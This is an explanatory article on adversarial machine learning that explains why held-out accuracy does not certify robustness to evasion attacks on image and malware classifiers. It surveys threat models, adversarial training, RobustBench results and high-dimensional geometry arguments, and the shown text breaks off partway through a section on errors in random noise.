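# Why held-out accuracy does not certify robustness to evasion, and how that robustness is evaluated

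## What does held-out accuracy measure, and what is robustness to evasion?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, or match an image of a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals. In machine learning, engineers fit a model to labelled examples instead of writing the classification rule by hand, then test it on labelled examples kept out of training. Held-out accuracy, which papers also call clean or standard accuracy, is the share of these test examples that the model classifies correctly.

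Robustness to evasion is a model's ability to correctly handle inputs that someone has deliberately altered, after training, to cause errors. A model can have high held-out accuracy and still get almost all such inputs wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these failures and other attacks on learned models.

### An average over random draws

Suppose examples come from a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. The accuracy of a model $f$ is the probability that $f(x) = y$ on a new pair drawn from $D$. We can't compute this probability exactly because $D$ is unknown, but we can easily estimate it by drawing $n$ pairs independently and taking the fraction that $f$ labels correctly. The estimate is good even for modest $n$. If a model gets 9,840 of 10,000 test images right, its true error rate lies within about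 a quarter of a percentage point of 1.6%, at 95% confidence.

A perfect test score gives an upper bound on the true error rate. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if a model makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, its error rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. The bound holds however complicated the model is, and whether or not anyone understands it.

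Held-out accuracy is a reliable estimate of accuracy in use only if the test images are drawn independently, played no part in building the model, and come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. An adversary breaks the last condition. Domingos (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the source of the data does not react to the analyst. In spam, fraud and intrusion detection the source does react, and a classifier's performance can fall quickly once it is in use.

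### What the attacker may do

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data (tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning). An adversarial perturbation is a change, within stated limits, chosen to cause an error, and the changed input is called an adversarial example.

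A threat model sets limits on the attacker by stating what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any error or a particular one, as when the maker of a malicious program wants it classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak. They also argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

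The attacker's capabilities determine the perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of an input that the threat model allows. For images, researchers usually define this set by a distance and an upper limit on it, the budget $\varepsilon$. Three distances are common. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, can illustrate them. It is a picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with gray levels from 0 to 255.

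- The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the attacker may shift every one of the 784 pixels by up to 8 gray levels, each in whichever direction helps.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all 784 pixels by 8 levels has length 28 × 8 = 224. With $\varepsilon = 224$ the attacker may do that, or may instead spend everything on one pixel and take it from nearly black to nearly white.
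- The L0 norm counts changed pixels. With $\varepsilon = 10$, ten pixels may take any value and the other 774 stay as they were.

Papers often rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a shift of 8 levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.03. The choice of norm affects how the altered image looks. L-infinity and L2 limits tend to produce a faint change over the whole picture. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how a limit on the plain sum of the changes (the L1 norm) concentrates them in a few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper.

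These sets are convenient but unrealistic. Someone disguising a malicious file can change it by any amount, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but defend them as a first test because a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform against such an attacker.

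### From an average to a maximum

Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the pair $(x, y)$, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Ordinary training and testing deal with the standard risk,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary change the input first. With $S$ as the set of allowed changes $\delta$, this gives the adversarial risk,

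$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the first expression is one minus accuracy. The second is one minus robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 98 of 100 test images correctly, but for 60 of those 98, some allowed perturbation causes an error. Its held-out accuracy is 98%, and its robust accuracy on the same images is 38%.

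A test set still lets us estimate the outer expectation. If a program could compute the inner maximum exactly for 10,000 test inputs, the resulting robust accuracy would have the usual margin of error, and the rule of three would apply to it as well. The difficulty is in computing the inner maximum.

A random sample of allowed changes gives a fair estimate of the average loss over $S$ but can miss the largest loss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. That failure rate may be tolerable if the only concern is random noise, but an attacker needs only one failing input and searches for it deliberately.

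The rule of three also fails for altered inputs, because the figure of 0.03% bounds only how often the model errs on inputs drawn from $D$. An attacker picks $x+\delta$ because the model gets it wrong, so the distribution of altered inputs depends on the model, and the held-out set contains no draws from that distribution. A larger held-out set would tighten the bound on the standard risk but would not solve this problem. Testing on altered inputs collected from past attacks would not be enough either, because it would measure accuracy only against those attacks.

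*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) notes that computing accuracy on a held-out set is often trivial, whereas evaluating robustness means arguing that no possible adversary can succeed. In practice, researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches the perturbation set for an input the model gets wrong. The attack may miss such inputs, so the reported robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. The alternative is a certificate, a proof that a given input has no adversarial example in the set.

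Readers also need to know the budget $\varepsilon$ to interpret robust accuracy. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as $\varepsilon$ grows. The curves for two models can cross, so the model with higher held-out accuracy ($\varepsilon = 0$) may be less accurate at a slightly larger $\varepsilon$. Reporting the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example also avoids fixing a single budget.

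### What counts as an error

Mądry and colleagues' formula compares the model's answer on the changed input with $y$, the label of the original, but not every paper does this. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature into three definitions, in which the function $c$ gives the true label and $x'$ is the changed version of $x$.

| Definition | Condition | The model's answer at $x'$ differs from |
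| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | its own answer on the original |
| Error region | $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | the truth at the new point |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \neq c(x)$ | the truth at the original point |

The three definitions coincide when the model classifies the original correctly, $f(x) = c(x)$, and the change is too small to alter the true label, $c(x') = c(x)$. Both conditions usually hold with images. For example, the model classifies a 3 correctly, and a person who looks at the altered picture still sees a 3. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. Small budgets also let researchers reuse the test set's labels instead of having someone label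 every altered picture.

Outside that situation, the definitions can give very different results. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because it is never wrong. Under the other two definitions it can have many, wherever a small change crosses a real boundary between classes and the model correctly changes its answer.

The prediction-change definition can also make a model look more robust than the error-region definition does. Diochnos and colleagues studied random strings of bits, labeled "true" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the real rule involves 5 bits and the learned rule wrongly requires 100. The learned rule almost always answers "false", and by their formula it takes about 50 bit flips on average to change that answer, so the model looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But an attacker can make the real label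 "true" by switching on whichever of the 5 bits are off, two or three on average, and the model still answers "false". Their bound for the error-region definition is at most 6 flips on average. They prefer that definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the model is wrong about the altered input.

All three are also statements about existence. They count an adversarial example whether or not anyone has the computing power to find it.

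### From spam filters to neural networks

The first adversaries of this kind were spammers. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC article about John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the email filter POPFile. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added to each copy, then trained a second, "evil" filter on the copies that got through to help him find the best words to add. Biggio and Roli date the research field to the same year, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed how to defeat linear spam filters. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer does best to start with the words that have the largest weights, misspelling those that suggest spam and inserting those that suggest legitimate mail.

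For some years, it seemed plausible that nonlinear models would resist evasion better than linear ones. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and disguised only 0.025% of the malicious examples, which they attributed to the model's complex nonlinear transformation. In Biggio and Roli's interpretation, the attack suited linear classifiers but was too weak for this nonlinear one.

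A stronger attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013). It follows the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. The researchers tested it on PDF malware detectors that classified almost all unaltered test files correctly. Each detector counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Nonlinear detectors, including neural networks, were harder to evade, but the attack still succeeded with high probability, even when the attacker had only a rough copy of the detector trained on 100 files. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were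 vulnerable after all.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what image networks learn, with no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's classification. The changes they found were hardly visible to people, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". One of their small digit networks misclassified 2% of ordinary test images. Random noise with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised that to 2.2%, while changes chosen to cause errors, of about the same average size, raised it to 100%.

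## How far apart are accuracy and robustness in trained models?

On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attack on many classifiers, an ordinarily trained image classifier has a held-out accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Robust accuracy here is accuracy when an attacker may shift every colour value in a test image by up to 8/255 (an L-infinity budget). The classifier is a convolutional network called WideResNet-28-10, and the test images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

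RobustBench also tests models on common corruptions, which imitate damage that happens to images without an attacker. The same network still classifies 73.46% of the corrupted images correctly. The corruptions are often much easier to see than the attacker's changes, but nobody chose them to make this network fail.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced the leaderboard in a paper also called *RobustBench*. They run AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, on every entry. They exclude some kinds of model, such as those that use randomness when they answer, because these tend to defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the model's lower accuracy under that attack.

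### What robust models give up

Papers on robustness usually compare a new robust model with older robust models, which hides how much held-out accuracy the new model has lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures that loss for all 186 robust models on RobustBench by comparing each one's accuracy with that of several ordinary models: the best on record, the median, the best available in the year the robust model appeared, and one with the same architecture. The data cover four combinations of dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

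| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean held-out accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best ordinary model (held-out) | Mean loss against same architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
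| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

The averages cover very different models. Four of the 98 models in the first row are called robust but have a robust accuracy below 2%. Another has a held-out accuracy of only 44.73% because its designers trained a small network whose robustness they could prove.

The size of the accuracy loss also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. In the first row, robust models trail the best ordinary model by 12 points on average, but part of that gap comes from the ordinary model's better architecture. The same-architecture figure is fairer but rough, because for about half of the models Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. Keeping only the exact matches barely changes the CIFAR-10 result, but it reduces the CIFAR-100 loss from 17.5 to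 14.0 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has 93.6% held-out and 75.28% robust accuracy, but RobustBench lists a stronger attack that lowers the robust figure to 73.10%. The leading model is now the one described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68% held-out and 73.71% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, Bunzel's most robust model has 78.80% held-out and 62.12% robust accuracy, at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10.

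### Adversarial training

Nearly all of these models owe their robustness to adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs that are recomputed against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues derived the method from the adversarial risk defined in the previous section. They look for the parameters $\theta$ that make this risk as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

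The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Training alternates between them:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, search the perturbation set for a change that raises the current model's loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven small steps in the direction that the gradient indicated, staying within the budget.
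3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The model is now slightly different, so the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

Danskin's theorem justifies the third step. Under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, so lowering the loss there lowers the adversarial risk. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but in the experiments the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

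The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single large gradient step instead of several small ones, the networks learned to handle those particular perturbations but had no robustness against the multi-step attack. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that ordinary training could make accurate gave the same answer to every input when trained against the strong attack. A robust classifier has to separate the whole perturbation sets around the training images, which can take a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

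Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% held-out accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its held-out accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy under their strongest attack was 45.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step search in adversarial training makes each training step take nine times as much computation. The protection also depends on the perturbation limit used in training, and the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier dropped sharply just beyond that limit.

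### Why ordinary training leaves models fragile

Models with nearly the same held-out accuracy can differ widely in robustness. Three of the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have held-out accuracies of 93.79%, 93.69% and 93.68%, which are well within sampling error of each other on 10,000 test images. Their robust accuracies are 0.26%, 63.89% and 73.71%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Such models may differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Stress tests, which probe a particular kind of behaviour, can reveal differences that the held-out score misses. The three models above illustrate this more loosely, since their designers trained them in different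 ways.

Underspecification explains how a fragile model can score as well as a robust one, but not why ordinary training so reliably produces fragile models instead of sometimes producing a robust one by luck. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that in standard networks, for any image and any other class, there is a nearby image that the network assigns to that class. They explain this by the geometry of the input space, which the next section covers. Other explanations start from the training data.

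Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that fragile patterns in the data really do help to predict the label, so a model trained only for accuracy will use them. Their definitions cover two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

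$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. It might be a texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, but so faint that a shift of 8/255 can replace it with its opposite. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so the greater robustness of a cat's ears gives them no advantage over this texture.

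Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. For one set, they took a training image and altered an unrelated second image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered image the first image's label. The altered image therefore carried the features that the robust network used, while its other features had no connection with the label. A new network given only ordinary training on such images had good held-out accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So ordinary training can produce a robust model if the fragile features are missing from the data, but building that data requires training a robust network first.

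Another experiment tested whether the fragile features are useful on their own. The researchers perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled it with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. A network trained on these images still classified the original, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy. The perturbations that made dogs register as cats must therefore have contained something that real cats have in common, rather than being meaningless.

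Separately trained models pick up similar fragile features, which also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. But these features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit any useful features. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make ordinarily trained models vulnerable, whatever other causes there may be.

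### Robust learning can need more data

A robust rule may exist but be hard to learn from the available examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proves this for a simple statistical model.

In one such example, each input consists of a million measurements. In the first class, each measurement has a mean of +1 or −1, following a fixed pattern, and in the second class the signs are reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 16 almost hides the pattern. The learner estimates the pattern by reversing the signs of the labelled examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. To classify a new input, it multiplies each measurement by the estimated mean for that position and assigns the input to the first class if the sum is positive.

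The learner needs only one labelled example to exceed 99.9% accuracy, because it adds up a million measurements that each give a weak hint about the label. If an attacker shifted every measurement by 0.5, a learner that knew the true pattern would still be close to 100% accurate, because the attack would only halve its average sum. But an estimate from one example is mostly noise, and the attacker gains from every noisy entry by shifting the corresponding measurement against it. Together, these shifts reduce the sum by more than six times its average, so robust accuracy is practically zero. The learner needs around 50 examples before its average sum is larger than the attack's effect.

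Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method avoids the problem. In their model, one training example can be enough for ordinary accuracy at any number of measurements $d$, but the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

Results on real images fit this account. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports adversarial training of a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data. With only the original CIFAR-10 training images, the network reached 77.2% held-out accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step attack. Adding generated images, in a ratio of nine to one, raised these to 94.4% and 73.8%. Held-out accuracy rose about as much as robust accuracy, so the network had been short of data for both, and the experiment can't separate the data needed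 for accuracy from the data needed for robustness.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a trade-off between the two can be inherent in the task. In their example, one robust feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and no allowed perturbation can reverse it. Many weak features each correlate only slightly with the label but together predict it almost perfectly, and an attacker can reverse all of them. A classifier that uses only the robust feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. To exceed 95% on unperturbed data, a classifier must let the weak features overrule the robust one when they disagree, and an attacker can create that disagreement. The theorem limits robust accuracy in this example to at most 19 times the held-out error rate, so a classifier with 99% held-out accuracy has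 a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The number 19 is 0.95/0.05, so the result depends on how often the sturdy feature is wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and achieve perfect accuracy and robustness. Photographs seem closer to that case, since people can usually recognise the object after a small perturbation. The theorem proves that a trade-off can exist, but whether CIFAR-10 or ImageNet has one is an empirical question.

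Results from recent models suggest that much of the observed loss in held-out accuracy came from too little data and computation. Bunzel reports that the average held-out accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Wu and colleagues improved both measures by training a larger model for five times as long. Held-out accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.76%, and robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 74.97%. The larger model's held-out accuracy is also higher than the ordinary WideResNet's 94.78%.

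Wu and colleagues also varied a setting that controls how much weight training gives to robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. Increasing it from 2 to 3 lowered held-out accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.09 points. Increasing it further lowered both.

Still, none of the 186 models in Bunzel's study is as accurate as the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust on ImageNet trail it by 13 points on average. When he compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the robust model was more accurate in only two cases, both by 0.4 points or less. A strict comparison would also give the ordinary model the same generated images and equally long training, which might raise its accuracy too.

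A model at the top of the leaderboard can still gain robust accuracy by giving up some held-out accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' model with one that compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and held-out accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer makes gradients less useful to an attacker, so Wang had to design a special attack to test it. Since a stronger attack lowered the earlier record by two points, the 76.4% needs independent testing before it counts as a new record.

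### How much can scale achieve?

Making ordinary models bigger helps somewhat. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks visibly altered the test images, with changes such as geometric masks, noise and unusual artistic styles. Models with ten times as much training data failed about 3 percentage points less often, and models ten times as large failed about 13 points less often. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two figures overlap. The attacks did not use the models' gradients, so they were much weaker than those on RobustBench.

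Scale improves robustness more when combined with adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a large vision transformer trained this way on about a billion images. The model raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points, to 71.0%, well above the best ImageNet model in Bunzel's data.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where this growth ends. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss, which for images of perfect quality is

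$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is here the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and $E$ remains. This remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their own best model took a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it assumes today's training methods.

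To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best model got wrong under attack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the image no longer clearly showed an object of its original class. In some, the attack had produced a recognisable object of a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people classified the 7,371 images that the model got right correctly too, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

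Salvatore and colleagues write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. That fits ordinary networks, which an almost invisible change can fool. To fool a much more robust network, an attack with the same budget sometimes has to change what the picture shows. In those cases, the usual assumption that a shift of 8/255 does not change the true label is wrong, and the benchmark counts a reasonable answer as an error.

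Invalid images account for only part of the gap. Without them, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The human figures are only a rough guide, because they come from just three members of a research team and the attack targeted the model rather than them. But the model still misclassifies 1,902 images whose original class remained recognisable, most of which it had classified correctly before the attack.

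## How can a model with almost no test errors have an error close to nearly every input?

An ordinary image classifier misclassifies about one in twenty CIFAR-10 test images, yet an attacker can cause an error on nearly every image by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Errors must therefore be rare among random inputs but close to almost all of them. This is normal in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, although it is hard to picture in two or three.

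### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the effect on an artificial task. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The model has to tell which sphere a point is on. Any boundary that stays in the gap between the spheres solves the task perfectly.

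The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and saw no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million, at 95% confidence.

Next they searched for errors. Starting from a random point on the inner sphere, they took a small step in the direction that raised the loss fastest, then rescaled the point to length 1 to return it to the sphere. They repeated this up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first error. The errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the starting points. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Even a large random test set therefore tests almost none of the region around each input.

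The search has to stay on the sphere because any model must change its answer somewhere in the gap between the two spheres, and a change there isn't necessarily an error. On the inner sphere the correct answer is always "inner", so any other answer is an error under all three definitions in the first section. The misclassified points are also as likely to occur as any others on the sphere, so they can't be explained as unnatural inputs of a kind the data distribution never produces, which is a popular explanation of adversarial examples.

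Gilmer and colleagues also plotted flat slices through the input space. In a slice along two random directions, the network's decision boundary was close to a perfect circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions chosen by the attack, the network misclassified the whole circle where the slice met the outer sphere. A circle is such a tiny part of a 500-dimensional sphere that random test points never land on it.

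The effect depended on dimension. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, though it could have missed some. At 100 dimensions, it found errors at a mean distance of about 0.7.

### A model that is wrong along most axes

To check whether the errors came from some peculiarity of deep networks, Gilmer and colleagues trained a much simpler model whose errors they could locate exactly. Their "quadratic network" has one hidden layer, which squares the values it computes. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it computes the score

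$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

and answers "outer" if the score is above 1. Here $z_i$ is the point's position along axis $i$, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ come from training. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose width along each axis depends on that axis's coefficient.

An inner point on axis $i$ has $z_i = 1$ and a score of $\alpha_i$, so the model gets it right only if $\alpha_i$ is at most 1. An outer point on the same axis has $z_i = 1.3$ and a score of $1.69\,\alpha_i$, so the model gets it right only if $\alpha_i$ is at least 0.59. The model makes no errors if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

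With unlimited training data, the quadratic network became perfect. With a million training points, 325 of its 500 coefficients ended up outside the correct range. It still made no errors on 20 million random test points, and its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. Another run had 394 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of $10^{-11}$.

These error rates are so low because a random point spreads its length over all 500 axes. On the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is around 1/500, so the score is close to the average coefficient. If that average is 0.8, a typical inner point scores about 0.8 and a typical outer point about 1.35, and the model gets both right. Individual coefficients can be badly wrong as long as their average stays in a suitable range.

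Suppose 499 coefficients are 0.8 and one is 3. The model then misclassifies an inner point if it lies more than about 0.30 from zero, in either direction, along the axis whose coefficient is 3. A random inner point is typically around 0.045 from zero along any one axis, and the chance that it is more than 0.30 away is on the order of $10^{-11}$. But an attacker can make the model misclassify almost any inner point by moving it about 0.3.

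Training on random points does little to correct such a coefficient, and even a quadratic network that started perfect acquired wrong coefficients when the researchers trained it further. A model can also be very accurate while ignoring much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that a rule of this type in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of around $10^{-14}$.

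### From an error rate to a distance

Let $E$ be the set of inner-sphere points that a model misclassifies, $\mu$ the share of the sphere that $E$ covers, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of $E$. Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every model, whatever its design. In $n$ dimensions it is approximately

$$d(E) \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

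where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$, because 99% of standard normal values are below 2.33.

The argument has three steps:

1. Pick any direction as "north". The height of a random point above the equator is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions, 98% of the sphere therefore lies within about 0.10 of the equator.
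2. Among all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from other points on average is a cap, the round region around a pole. This is a known theorem of geometry.
3. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere has to reach down to a height of $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$. Most points are near the equator, so they are about 0.10 from the cap. If the errors have any other shape, they are at least as close on average.

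At an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the mean distance to the nearest error is thus at most 0.10. Because of the square root of $n$ in the formula, this limit falls to 0.01 in 50,000 dimensions at the same error rate. The table gives the limit in 500 dimensions for other error rates, and the number of error-free test points needed to establish each rate by the rule of three.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible mean distance to an error | Error-free test points needed |
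| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.10 | 300 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.17 | 30,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.21 | 3 million |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.25 | 300 million |
| $10^{-11}$ | 0.30 | 300 billion |

To triple the distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.30, the error rate must be a billion times lower, and confirming that rate takes a billion times more test points.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks, covering three designs and five amounts of training data. The largest had eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. In every network, the mean distance to an error was close to the maximum possible for its error rate. The comparison includes only stages of training where a million random points were enough to estimate the error rate, so it excludes the most accurate models.

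On this task, then, a model needs a very low error rate to be robust. But a low error rate doesn't guarantee robustness, because the bound only limits how far away the errors can be, and they could be much closer. For example, the errors could fill a small region around each point of a fine grid covering the whole sphere. Every input would then be close to an error, and shrinking the regions would make the error rate as small as we like. No held-out error rate above zero can rule out this arrangement, and no finite test can show that the true error rate is exactly zero.

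### Errors in random noise

A held-out set normally contains unaltered inputs. A tester could instead make many copies of one image, add different random noise to each, and count how often the model gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes the best case that this sampled error rate is informative about robustness.

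The relation is exact for a linear model, whose boundary is flat. If independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, the L2 distance from the clean image $x_0$ to the nearest error is

$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

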